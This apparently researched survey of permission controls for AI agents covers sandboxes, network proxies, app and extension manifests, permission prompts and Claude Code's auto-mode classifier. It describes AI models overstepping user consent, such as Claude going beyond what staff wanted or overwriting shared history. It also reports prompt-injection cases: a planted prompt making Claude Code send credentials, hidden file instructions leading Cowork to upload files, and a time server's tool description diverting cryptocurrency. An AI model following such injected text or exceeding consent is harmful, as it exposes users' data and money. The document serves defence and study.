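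Private data also needs a limit on the total disclosed, since several small disclosures can add up to a large one. In *FactGate* (2026), a gateway between agents and a database, all the sub-agents of a task share one record of what they have seen. A parent agent can't get around the limit by splitting its questions among sub-agents, and a fact that two of them request counts only once. But a second task for the same user starts with an empty record, so several tasks together can extract more than the limit for one task.

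## Sandboxes

The policies and tokens described so far limit requests that pass through a host, a gateway or a remote service. A script that comes with the PDF skill can bypass them by opening a file directly through the operating system. A sandbox limits which files, networks and other programs a process (a running program) can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces these limits.

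Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both permission rules and a sandbox. Anthropic explains that the rules apply before a command runs and depend on its text, while the sandbox applies to the running process. Suppose the assistant asks to run `python extract.py invoice-31.pdf`. A rule can allow or refuse it, but the command's text doesn't show that the script also uploads the user's tax return. A sandbox without network access blocks the upload, even if the script starts a second program to do it, because the limits extend to every process that the command starts.

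A sandbox's limits apply regardless of what the model has been told. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a researcher at the company tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt asked the agent to send login credentials to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences against prompt injection had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that hides the credentials or blocks the address would still stop the transfer.

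### The layers

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program has to ask it for every file, network connection or new process, and these requests are called system calls. Sandboxes limit a program in several ways, which developers often combine:

| Layer | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File and process isolation | Opening files outside permitted folders; interfering with other programs | Flaws in the kernel, which the process still uses |
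| System-call filter | Whole kinds of request, such as opening a network connection | Harm through the requests it permits |
| Container | Reaching the host's files and processes, except those the operator shares | Flaws in the kernel, which containers usually share with the host |
| Small virtual machine | The same, but with a separate kernel | Shared folders and permitted connections |
| WebAssembly | Calling anything outside the program except functions the host supplies | Harm through those functions |
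| Network proxy | Connecting to hosts that aren't on a list | Sending the wrong data to hosts that are |

On Linux, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the computer's files. Codex adds seccomp, a system-call filter. On macOS, both use the built-in Seatbelt. Anthropic's chat site runs code in containers with gVisor, which handles many system calls itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel. WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, and WASI gives those programs functions from outside the program as capabilities.

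A virtual machine gives the strongest separation of these, but the operator can undo much of it by sharing folders. Docker's small virtual machines for agents block all outbound web traffic unless a rule allows it, according to Docker's *Default security posture*. But by default the agent works directly on the user's project files, so deleting a file inside the virtual machine also deletes it outside.

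The network proxy in Claude Code is a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. A sandboxed command on Linux has no direct network connection, so it must go through the proxy, which checks each host's name against a list of approved hosts. A program that ignores the proxy can't connect to anything, even an approved host. The proxy also refuses an approved name that points to the user's own machine, where other services may be running.

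### Why file and network limits need each other

If the PDF skill's script can read private files and reach the internet, it can send those files to a stranger. Blocking the network prevents this only if the sandbox also restricts which files the script can change. Otherwise, the script could add a command to a startup file that the user's terminal runs each time it opens. The terminal runs outside the sandbox, so the command would have the user's full access, including to the network.

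The mandatory controls listed by NVIDIA's AI Red Team block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the workspace, and writes to configuration files anywhere. Configuration files need this protection because some of them specify which programs an agent starts. Claude Code's sandbox protects Claude Code's settings, skills and hooks even in folders where commands may otherwise write. Hooks are commands that the agent's software runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session.

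### Defaults in three coding agents

The makers of coding agents have chosen quite different defaults. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes*, which describes the agent in the Cursor code editor:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until someone turns it on | On | On for commands that can run inside it |
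| Where commands can write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Workspace, including temporary folders | Workspace and temporary folders |
| Network | No hosts at first; asks about each new one | Off | A built-in list of sites that developers use |
| A command that needs more access | May run outside the sandbox after approval | Needs approval | Goes to a classifier, a model that reviews it |

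The Claude Code column mostly describes what happens after the user turns the sandbox on. Even then, commands can read nearly every file on the computer, including files containing passwords, unless the user blocks access. By default, Cursor also lets commands read files outside the workspace. The network limits are especially important because both defaults let commands read so widely.

The products also differ in what they do when a sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code runs commands without it, though an administrator can change this. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the selected policy. Refusing is safer, because a user who has turned on a sandbox is likely to assume it is working.

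All three sandboxes restrict the commands the agent runs but leave much of the agent itself outside. In Claude Code, the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead of running in the sandbox. Codex has separate controls for MCP servers and connected apps. Zed, another code editor with an agent, sandboxes only its terminal and web-fetching tools.

### What a skill or plug-in inherits

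An installed component may therefore run partly inside the sandbox and partly outside it. If the PDF skill's instructions tell Claude Code to run a script, the script runs as a shell command in the session's sandbox, if the user has turned it on. Codex treats skills similarly. A February 2026 change to OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* includes tests that a skill with no declared permissions inherits the current sandbox and that a skill with declared permissions is limited to them.

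A Claude Code plug-in can include hooks and local MCP servers as well as scripts. The hooks and servers run outside the command sandbox with the user's full access, and Anthropic notes that the servers start automatically when the user enables the plug-in. A hostile author who expects users to have the sandbox on would put the harmful code in a hook.

Red Hat states in a guide for plug-in developers that nothing in a Claude Code plug-in runs in a sandbox. This is true of hooks and local servers, and of everything else under the default settings, but the sandbox does cover some scripts once it is on. Red Hat also notes that users agree only to the installation, although a skill may later call a command that runs a script that contacts a server. If that server is remote, its operator can change what it returns without changing the plug-in, and no sandbox on the user's computer can limit what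 the server does with the data it receives.

Users can isolate hooks and local servers too by running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a tool that applies the same kind of isolation to any program.

### The 84% fall in permission prompts

Because a sandbox limits what a command can damage, Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking the user about each one. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use (*権限プロンプトの先へ*, 2025, a Japanese translation of its announcement).

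The figure measures how often the agent interrupted people, which matters because people who see too many prompts tend to stop reading them. It doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether users judged the remaining prompts more carefully. An agent that never asked for permission and had no sandbox would score 100%.

### Boundary-Bench

Fewer interruptions are worth little if the agent can no longer do its work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this cost with Boundary-Bench, which adds security limits to Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing test of coding agents. They tested 12 agents, each consisting of a model and the software that runs it, and gave each agent three attempts at each of 89 tasks under three policies:

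- **No limits.** The agent has administrator rights, a writable file system and an open network.
- **Ordinary user.** The agent loses its administrator rights, and the researchers add no file or network limits.
- **Full limits.** The agent can reach only 205 approved domains and write only to a few folders, and the system removes further privileges.

The agents got no warning about the limits and encountered them as ordinary error messages. Seven tasks became impossible under full limits, for example because they required installing a program in a protected folder. For the other 82, the researchers confirmed that a permitted solution existed. The table shows average success on those 82 tasks, followed by results on all 89 for the agents whose costs rose least and most:

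| | No limits | Ordinary user | Full limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 agents, success on 82 tasks | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, success on 89 tasks | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, cost | $13.28 | $14.25 | $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, success on 89 tasks | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, cost | $46.20 | $81.59 | $123.49 |

On tasks that remained possible under the restrictions, the agents kept about nine-tenths of their success rate, which contradicts the claim that restrictions make agents useless. Every agent did worse and cost more under full limits. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on the full set of tasks fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its costs rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5 lost only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%.

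About three-quarters of the average loss came from removing administrator rights. A coding agent on a laptop normally runs as an ordinary user already, so the last two columns are the more relevant comparison for it. Between them, the average success rate fell by only 1.8 points, although the cost of running Grok 4.5 rose by another 51%. The last step changed network, file and privilege limits together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the difference.

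The agents rarely gave up. Early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. The researchers read 200 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna under full limits, 100 on each of two tasks, to find out what had raised the cost. Almost all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code when the agent couldn't install them normally. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks, while the success rate stayed at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

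The losses were concentrated in tasks whose usual method no longer worked. Terminal-Bench supplies a reference solution for each task, and 50 of these solutions still ran under full limits. Success on those tasks barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs averaged 2.59 times the unrestricted level. Operators can therefore run their normal procedures under a planned policy and fix whatever breaks before giving the work to an agent.

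Real sandboxes might hinder agents less than this. The researchers deliberately didn't add domains that particular tasks needed, whereas an operator can approve a site that its staff use every day. Claude Code also reports the blocked host to the model, which may prevent some useless retries. In Boundary-Bench, runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals. The benchmark covers only terminal work, with three attempts per task, and it measures how much the limits hinder agents without testing whether they stop attacks.

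### Permitted acts

The invoice assistant needs to reach the mail service, so its sandbox has to allow that connection, whatever the assistant sends through it. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the hostname and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. OpenAI warns that Codex's domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) said that sandboxing would leave even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". A case in the company's later account shows that this claim was too strong. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to upload a user's files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as intended, but its list of allowed hosts included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs in order to work, so the upload went through.

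Anthropic now recommends treating an allowed domain as permission to use every function it offers. It fixed the problem in Cowork with a proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session's own token. Its documentation also warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out. Cursor's default list of allowed domains includes github.com.

A sandbox can also hide credentials from the commands it runs. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real access token, and have the proxy insert the token when the command contacts an approved host. The PDF skill's script then can't steal the mail token, but if it has the placeholder and can reach the mail service, it can still send mail. Preventing that requires checking the message and its recipient, or running the script in a separate sandbox.

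Sandboxes can also have flaws. Anthropic reports that widely used components such as gVisor and virtual-machine software have been dependable, and that the weak points were components it had built itself.

### One sandbox or several

A single container around the whole agent protects the user's computer from the agent, but it doesn't protect the agent's components from each other. The container must allow at least every permission that any component needs, and without further limits, every component can use all of them. In the invoice task, the mail tool needs a token and a connection to the mail service, while the PDF script needs only one file. If they share a container, the script may be able to use the token and the connection too. Sub-agents in Claude Code likewise use their parent's sandbox settings.

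With separate sandboxes, the PDF script could have read-only access to one invoice and no network access, while the mail tool could reach the mail service but not the user's other files. *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that Anthropic's runtime can wrap a single MCP server in its own sandbox. The PDF script is easy to sandbox because it needs so little access.

Other components are harder to separate. Someone has to write a policy for each one and update it when the component changes, and the host has to pass data between them. In Anthropic's comparison of its own products, a process sandbox adds little delay, a container takes time to start and a virtual machine has to boot fully, so giving every small tool its own virtual machine would be slow. Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Companies that tried Cowork found their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual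 machine.

Anthropic at first ran Cowork's local MCP servers inside that virtual machine, but moved them out because they were hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some needed a database or another program on the user's computer. The company now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow. This is convenient, but it restores the servers' direct access to the user's computer, which the virtual machine had removed.

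Separate sandboxes work only for components that run as processes. A skill made up only of written instructions has no process of its own and acts through the model's requests, including requests to tools in other sandboxes. To isolate such a skill, the host has to load it into a sub-agent with its own conversation and very few tools.

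## Declared permissions in mobile apps and browser extensions

Someone has to write the policy for each component's sandbox, and the component's developer usually knows best what it needs. Phones and browsers have long relied on this. A developer lists the permissions a program wants in a manifest, a file that comes with the program, and the platform refuses it everything else. A Chrome extension that finds invoices in a webmail account might have this manifest:

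```
{
  "name": "Invoice Finder",
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "permissions": ["storage"],
  "optional_permissions": ["downloads"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://mail.example.com/*"]
}
```

The extension can save its settings and can read and change pages on one mail site. It has to ask again before managing downloads.

A manifest has several purposes, and evidence that it serves one is weak evidence about the others. Users and store reviewers can read it before the program runs and may notice that a simple game requests permission to delete files. If an attacker hijacks an honest but badly written program, the attacker gets only the permissions in the manifest. The manifest also restricts a dishonest developer, but less reliably, because that developer wrote it.

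Warning users and limiting damage both depend on dangerous permissions being uncommon, according to the announcement of a talk in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, a University of California series. If every program asks for them, the permission list doesn't help anyone spot a bad program, and hijacking an average program still does serious harm.

### Android apps that asked for too much

Android 2.2, released in 2010, had 134 permissions. When an app asked for the user's contacts, a system process outside the app checked whether the app had the right permission. The app's own copy of the system library sometimes checked too, but the app could bypass that copy. The kernel checked permission for internet access.

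*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) investigated whether apps requested more permissions than they used. Google's documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 methods (functions that an app can call), so the researchers first altered Android to log every permission check and ran automated tests covering 85% of its programming interface. The tests found 1,259 methods that needed a permission. The researchers then built Stowaway, a tool that finds the calls in an app's compiled code and compares the permissions they need with those in the app's manifest.

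The researchers sampled 940 apps, chiefly the most popular ones in October 2010. They checked Stowaway's warnings by hand on 40 apps and confirmed that 17 had unnecessary permissions. Stowaway could fully analyse 795 of the remaining 900 and flagged 32.7% of those, or about 30% after allowing for false alarms. Most of the flagged apps had one extra permission, and 94% had four or fewer.

This pattern suggests confusion more than greed. Some developers chose permissions with plausible names or copied bad advice from message boards. Others requested permissions for work that another app did for them. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's camera app, which already had it. But Android also gave developers a reason to request too many permissions. An app didn't update automatically if its new version requested more permissions, so it was convenient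 to request them all at the start.

Stowaway counts a permission as necessary if the app's code might use it. A torch app that collects the user's location for advertisers would therefore pass, even though it doesn't need the location to work as a torch. The 30% figure is the share of apps whose manifests listed permissions that their code didn't use, and the share with more access than their users wanted could be much higher.

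### Data that apps obtained without permission

A manifest limits an app only if the app has no other way to get the data. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) looked for apps that got data without the required permission. They ran 252,864 versions of 88,113 apps from the US Google Play Store on real phones with a modified version of Android. A program tapped and swiped at random in each version for ten minutes while the researchers recorded the app's network traffic. They decoded the traffic and searched it for locations and identifiers that the app had no permission to read. When they found some, they reverse-engineered the app to see how it had obtained the data, then searched the other apps for the same code.

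| Data | How apps obtained it | Apps caught sending it | Apps containing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone's unique number (IMEI) | A hidden file in shared storage | 13 | 159 |
| The phone's network hardware address | A direct request to the kernel | 42 | 12,408 |
| The Wi-Fi router's address, which can reveal location | Sources such as the phone's table of nearby network addresses | 5 | 355 |
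| GPS location | Location data stored in photos | 1 | 1 |

The researchers caught at most 61 apps, fewer than one in a thousand. The true number could be higher, because random tapping doesn't reach every part of an app and the search covered only some kinds of data. The count of 12,408 apps is closer to a maximum, because the code came from the game engine Unity and the researchers didn't see most of those apps run it. The tests therefore rarely caught apps bypassing Android's permissions, but 14% of the apps contained Unity code that could do so.

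The hidden file shows how apps can share data that only some of them have permission to read. Several apps included a library from the Chinese company Salmonads. If one of these apps had permission to read the phone's unique number, the library saved the number in the file, and copies of the library in other apps read it from there. When the researchers replaced the file's contents with random values, the library sent those values to Salmonads.

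Android also gives every library inside an app all of the app's permissions. If the user lets a map app access their location, an advertising library inside the app can access it too. Similarly, when an agent's components share one container, each component has all of the container's permissions.

### Flawed extensions in Firefox and Chrome

Early Firefox extensions ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read any of the user's files or start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) examined 25 popular extensions and found that 88% didn't need full privileges. But 76% used more powerful functions than their work required, which made it hard to reduce their privileges without changing the functions that Firefox offered. Google adopted the paper's alternative design for Chrome.

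Chrome divides an extension into two parts. Content scripts read and change web pages and have few privileges. The core holds the permissions declared in the manifest and doesn't interact with web pages directly. Chrome also keeps a page's code separate from the content scripts running on it.

Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, tested how well this design contained mistakes by honest developers. They reviewed 100 extensions from June 2011, half of them the most popular and half chosen at random, and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. In 27 extensions an attacker could take over the core. The researchers rated these by the worst damage that the manifest still allowed:

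| Severity | What an attacker would gain | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| High | Access to pages on every website | 12 |
| Medium | Private data such as browsing history, or pages on sensitive sites | 8 |
| Low | Pages on harmless sites, or ways to annoy the user | 3 |
| None | No permissions | 4 |

This is the best evidence here that manifests limit damage. Without the permission system, an attacker would have gained all of the browser's privileges in all 27 cases. The system substantially reduced the damage in 15 of them. It helped little in the other 12 because those extensions had access to every website, so an attacker could still read the user's email and bank pages.

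The researchers expected careless developers to request more permissions, but found no sign of this. The extensions with vulnerable cores requested slightly fewer permissions than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. A short permission list therefore isn't evidence of well-written code.

Splitting an extension in two worked less reliably, because developers sometimes let the weaker part control the stronger one. Of 61 extensions with content scripts that had no such flaw, 23 would have let a hijacked script use some or all of the core's permissions. In AdBlock, the content script sent the core the name of a function to run. The developer intended this for a few harmless functions, but the core would also accept `eval`, which runs any code it receives. An orchestrator that acts on whatever a sub-agent reports has much the same weakness.

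Carlini and colleagues also calculated that banning scripts loaded over unencrypted connections and scripts embedded in a page's HTML would have prevented 47 of the 50 vulnerabilities in extension cores. They wanted the bans to be mandatory because 31 of the 100 developers had ignored even simple optional precautions. A manifest reduces the harm from such mistakes but can't make them less common.

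### Why extensions kept asking for every site

Broad permissions remained common. Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, compared the manifests of 136,018 browser extensions from December 2019 with the functions their code called. Only 37.8% complied with least privilege by this test.

More recent figures depend heavily on what counts as a dangerous permission. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) analysed 101,414 Chrome extensions collected in August and September 2022 and found 4,169, about 4%, that could read the contents of any request the browser sent, including passwords. Nineteen of them had at least 500,000 users each. LayerX's *The AI Tool in Your Browser Is Probably the Biggest Security Risk* puts nearly 75% of extensions in its "high or critical" categories and 3% in the low one.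 LayerX sells browser security and defines these categories itself, so its figure doesn't show that the problem has grown since 2022. Many of the 442 AI-powered Chrome extensions that Incogni reviewed for a 2026 report could read what was happening on websites, according to Help Net Security's *Grammarly and QuillBot are among widely used Chrome extensions*.

Many extensions have a good reason to request access to every site. The developer of a password manager or spelling checker can't predict which sites its users will visit. But Chrome's rules also encouraged broad requests. At installation, users had to accept every required permission or do without the extension. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a page from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that users have to agree again if an update needs more permissions. A developer who might need another site later could avoid that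 interruption by requesting access to every site from the start.

The warnings didn't always match the danger either. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues note that Chrome warned users when an extension asked to show notifications, but not when it asked for the two permissions that together let it alter and block network traffic.

### Manifest V3

Google announced Manifest V3, a new version of the extension system, in 2019. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) found that fewer than 5% of extensions had switched before Google paused the transition in 2023.

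Manifest V3's best-known change affects ad blockers. *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the older system let an extension inspect each network request and decide whether to cancel it. Under Manifest V3, the extension gives the browser a list of rules to apply. An extension that only blocks ads therefore no longer needs to see which pages the user requests. It is also less flexible, because the browser limits the number and complexity of the rules. Developers still disagree about how much this weakened ad blockers.

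The same idea could help agents. A skill that sorts mail by sender could give the host a set of sorting rules, and the host could apply them without showing the skill any messages. This wouldn't work for a skill that has to interpret the text of the messages.

Manifest V3 also stops extensions from running code downloaded from elsewhere, so a reviewer can see the code that will run. But an extension can still ask for access to every site, read the pages there and watch network requests, though it can't block them as it could under Manifest V2.

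Chrome now lets users limit an extension to particular sites or to when they click on it. Developers can also make site access optional. The sample manifest from Chrome for Developers requires access to one site and lists all others as optional. Reviewers have to check more than the obvious fields, because an extension can also get access to sites through its content scripts, according to Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ*.

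These controls reduce the number of pages an extension can read, but they don't limit what it does with the pages it is allowed to read. The Invoice Finder needs to read the user's mail site, which probably contains more private information than all their other browsing.

### AgentBound

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies the manifest to MCP servers. It adapts Android's permission vocabulary, leaving out permissions that only make sense on a phone and adding ones for desktop computers, such as running commands and reading environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. The paper calls these permissions "capabilities", but they are permission strings such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`.

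AgentBound works in three steps:

1. The server's manifest lists general permissions, such as reading files or making network connections.
2. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and web addresses. A request for a kind of access that isn't in the manifest stops the server.
3. The server runs in a container that can reach only what the user approved.

Few servers have manifests today, and there are far too many tools to cover by hand. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Bühler and colleagues therefore had language models write manifests for 296 of the most popular servers. GPT-5 mini drafted five versions of each manifest from the server's code and documentation, and GPT-5 merged the drafts.

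The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 80.9%, but this is based on only 21 answers. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% didn't reply. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it and weren't counted. Developers who reply may also differ from those who don't.

In a more careful test, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The models agreed with them on 787 of 816 individual decisions, or 96.4%. That rate overstates how well the models did, because most servers need only a few of the possible permissions and many of the decisions were easy refusals. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would make a server fail but wouldn't expose the user to more risk.

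The manifests also show that a list of general permissions reveals little about a server. Of the 296 servers, 83.1% needed to make network connections and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both, which is enough to leak private files. Because most servers have this combination, a reviewer can't use it to pick out a bad one. The protection comes almost entirely from the particular folders and addresses the user approves.

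To test that protection, the researchers ran 14 malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks on eight of them and failed on five. The result for the last one depended on the attack used. AgentBound stopped a fake Google Maps server that secretly switched to the attacker's address, because the container allowed only Google's. It didn't stop an attack that abused a database the server was supposed to use. The container added less than a millisecond to each operation.

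In these tests, the manifests described what the servers ought to do. The Maps server's manifest, for example, came from the original, harmless version. If a model writes a manifest from code that is already malicious, the manifest may list the attacker's access as something the server needs. A person would then have to notice the strange address there.

### Where agents differ from apps

Stowaway could compare a manifest with an app's code because the code determined which calls the app could make. A skill made of written instructions makes no calls until a model reads it and decides what to do. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of ClawHub, notes that the same skill text can have different powers on different hosts. Skills on ClawHub also almost never declare their permissions in a structured form. Even a careful author would struggle to write one list of permissions that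 suits every request, as with the repository skill in SkillScope.

An app's code can change after review too. Reardon and colleagues cite research that found around 30% of Android apps loaded code while running. Manifest V3 bans extensions from loading outside code, but a similar ban would be very hard to apply to skills, because any web page or email that a skill has the agent read can act as new instructions.

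The risk from a component also depends on which others are installed. One of the attacks that AgentBound missed came from a server that reports the time. Its tool description contained an instruction to send cryptocurrency transfers to a particular address whenever the model used another server's wallet tool. The wallet server would make the payment, so the time server needed no permission to move money. Its manifest could be accurate and its container could work correctly without preventing the attack. The Android apps that pooled their permissions needed a hidden file to do so, but an agent's components don't, because they all add text to a conversation that the model reads.

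Manifests are most useful for components whose needs don't change, such as the PDF skill's script, which never needs the network. For a component with broader uses, a manifest can set an upper limit, but someone still has to choose the folders and addresses for each task. In AgentBound, the user does this. In the experiments, one of the testers approved the permissions, so the results don't measure how well the system would protect someone who clicks "allow" without reading.

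## Permission prompts and automatic approval

Many people do click "allow" without reading. Platforms still treat the click as the user's consent, and the case for doing so has four premises:

1. The user notices the prompt.
2. The user understands what it asks for.
3. The user can foresee what the component will do if they agree.
4. The user is free to refuse.

If any of these is false, the user may have clicked a button without deciding anything. Researchers tested all four on phones years before coding agents began asking permission to run commands.

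### Android's install screens

Android originally listed an app's declared permissions on the last screen before installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and interviewed 25 others, whom they watched installing apps on their own phones. They didn't tell the interviewees beforehand that the study was about security.

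Only 4 of 24 people looked at the permissions while installing a coupon app. Another 10 knew about the permissions list but ignored it, and the remaining 10 didn't know it existed. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app, which is almost the same proportion.

Three of the people who ignored the list said they used to read it but had stopped. This looks like habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings, so users had many chances to get used to them.

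Few people understood the warnings either. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. The marking was strict, because an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, but the interviewees also did badly. On average, they correctly explained 39% of the permissions of an app they had recently used.

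The researchers then asked whether that app could send text messages without the user's knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. The question is hard because, to conclude that an app can't send texts, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for sending them and notice that it isn't on the list.

Five of the 25 knew about the list and understood most of their app's permissions. Only two of those five had ever cancelled an installation because of it.

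### The same permission in a different context

A user who understands the permission "access your location" may still not foresee when an app will use it. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected data or functions. About 75% of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, often because the screen was off.

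At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app requested something sensitive. Participants would have blocked 35% of these 423 requests, including 29% of those made while the app was visible and 43% of those made while it was in the background. Their main reasons were that the app didn't seem to need the data or that the data was too private.

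Apps requested sensitive permissions about once every 20 seconds, which is too often to ask the user every time. Apple's iOS and, from version 6, Android ask the first time an app requests a sensitive kind of data, and then reuse the answer. The user has some context for that first decision, but later requests may come in a different context. Participants who judged two requests by the same app for the same permission gave matching answers only 51.3% of the time. When the app was visible for both requests or hidden for both, their answers matched 83.5% of the time.

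First-use prompts did better in a larger study. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, followed 131 people for an average of 32 days and asked them about a request as it happened, about once a day. Reusing the first answer would have matched 84% of their decisions and gone against their wishes in nearly one case in six. Approving everything at installation would have matched 25%. The difference from the 2015 result may come partly from asking people on the spot instead of showing them screenshots days later.

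The researchers also trained a classifier on each person's past decisions, whether the app was visible, and habits such as how the person locked the screen. It matched 96.8% of decisions and prompted the user only when its confidence was low.

### Refusals since the change

First-use prompts let people refuse one permission and keep the app. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded about 36,000 decisions that 1,719 people in ten countries made on their own phones. Participants refused 16.7% of requests, close to the 16% in an earlier American study. They refused 12.2% of the requests they had expected and 26.9% of those they hadn't, so at least some of them were paying attention to what the apps requested.

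People also tended to choose narrower access when it was offered. Android 10 let them share their location only while using an app, and two-thirds of those who granted location access on that version chose that option.

People didn't always feel free to refuse, though. In 25% of the grants that the researchers asked about, the user thought the app wouldn't work otherwise. Users refused 7.1% of requests when the app explained them, compared with 15.4% when it didn't. That is good if the explanation is true, but Cao and colleagues cite research that found many apps' explanations to be wrong. An agent can write a fluent explanation for any request, including one that a hidden instruction in an invoice led it to make.

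### Approval rates for coding agents

A coding agent that asks before every command can show dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, so they are willing to object when asked about the whole approach.

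Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone with a live database at stake would probably look harder. The fall within sessions is more worrying than the low average, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

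Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Sandboxing can reduce the need for prompts, and a model can answer prompts in place of the user.

### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier takes over most of the user's approvals:

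1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model separate from the agent. This includes shell commands, web requests and starting sub-agents.
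4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action it should block, or tool results, which might contain injected instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

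Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later release that made it the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. It stopped 800 that a person had approved and allowed only 6 that a person had stopped. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

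Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where consent is especially hard to judge. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Each request has a clear goal but leaves open which items the agent may touch or how much risk is acceptable.

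Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code and two other agents. The results for Claude Code vary enormously with the type of task:

| Test of auto mode | Type of task | Forbidden actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff sessions | Everyday coding | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
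| Anthropic, planted commands | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Ambiguous operations work | 81.0% | Not given |
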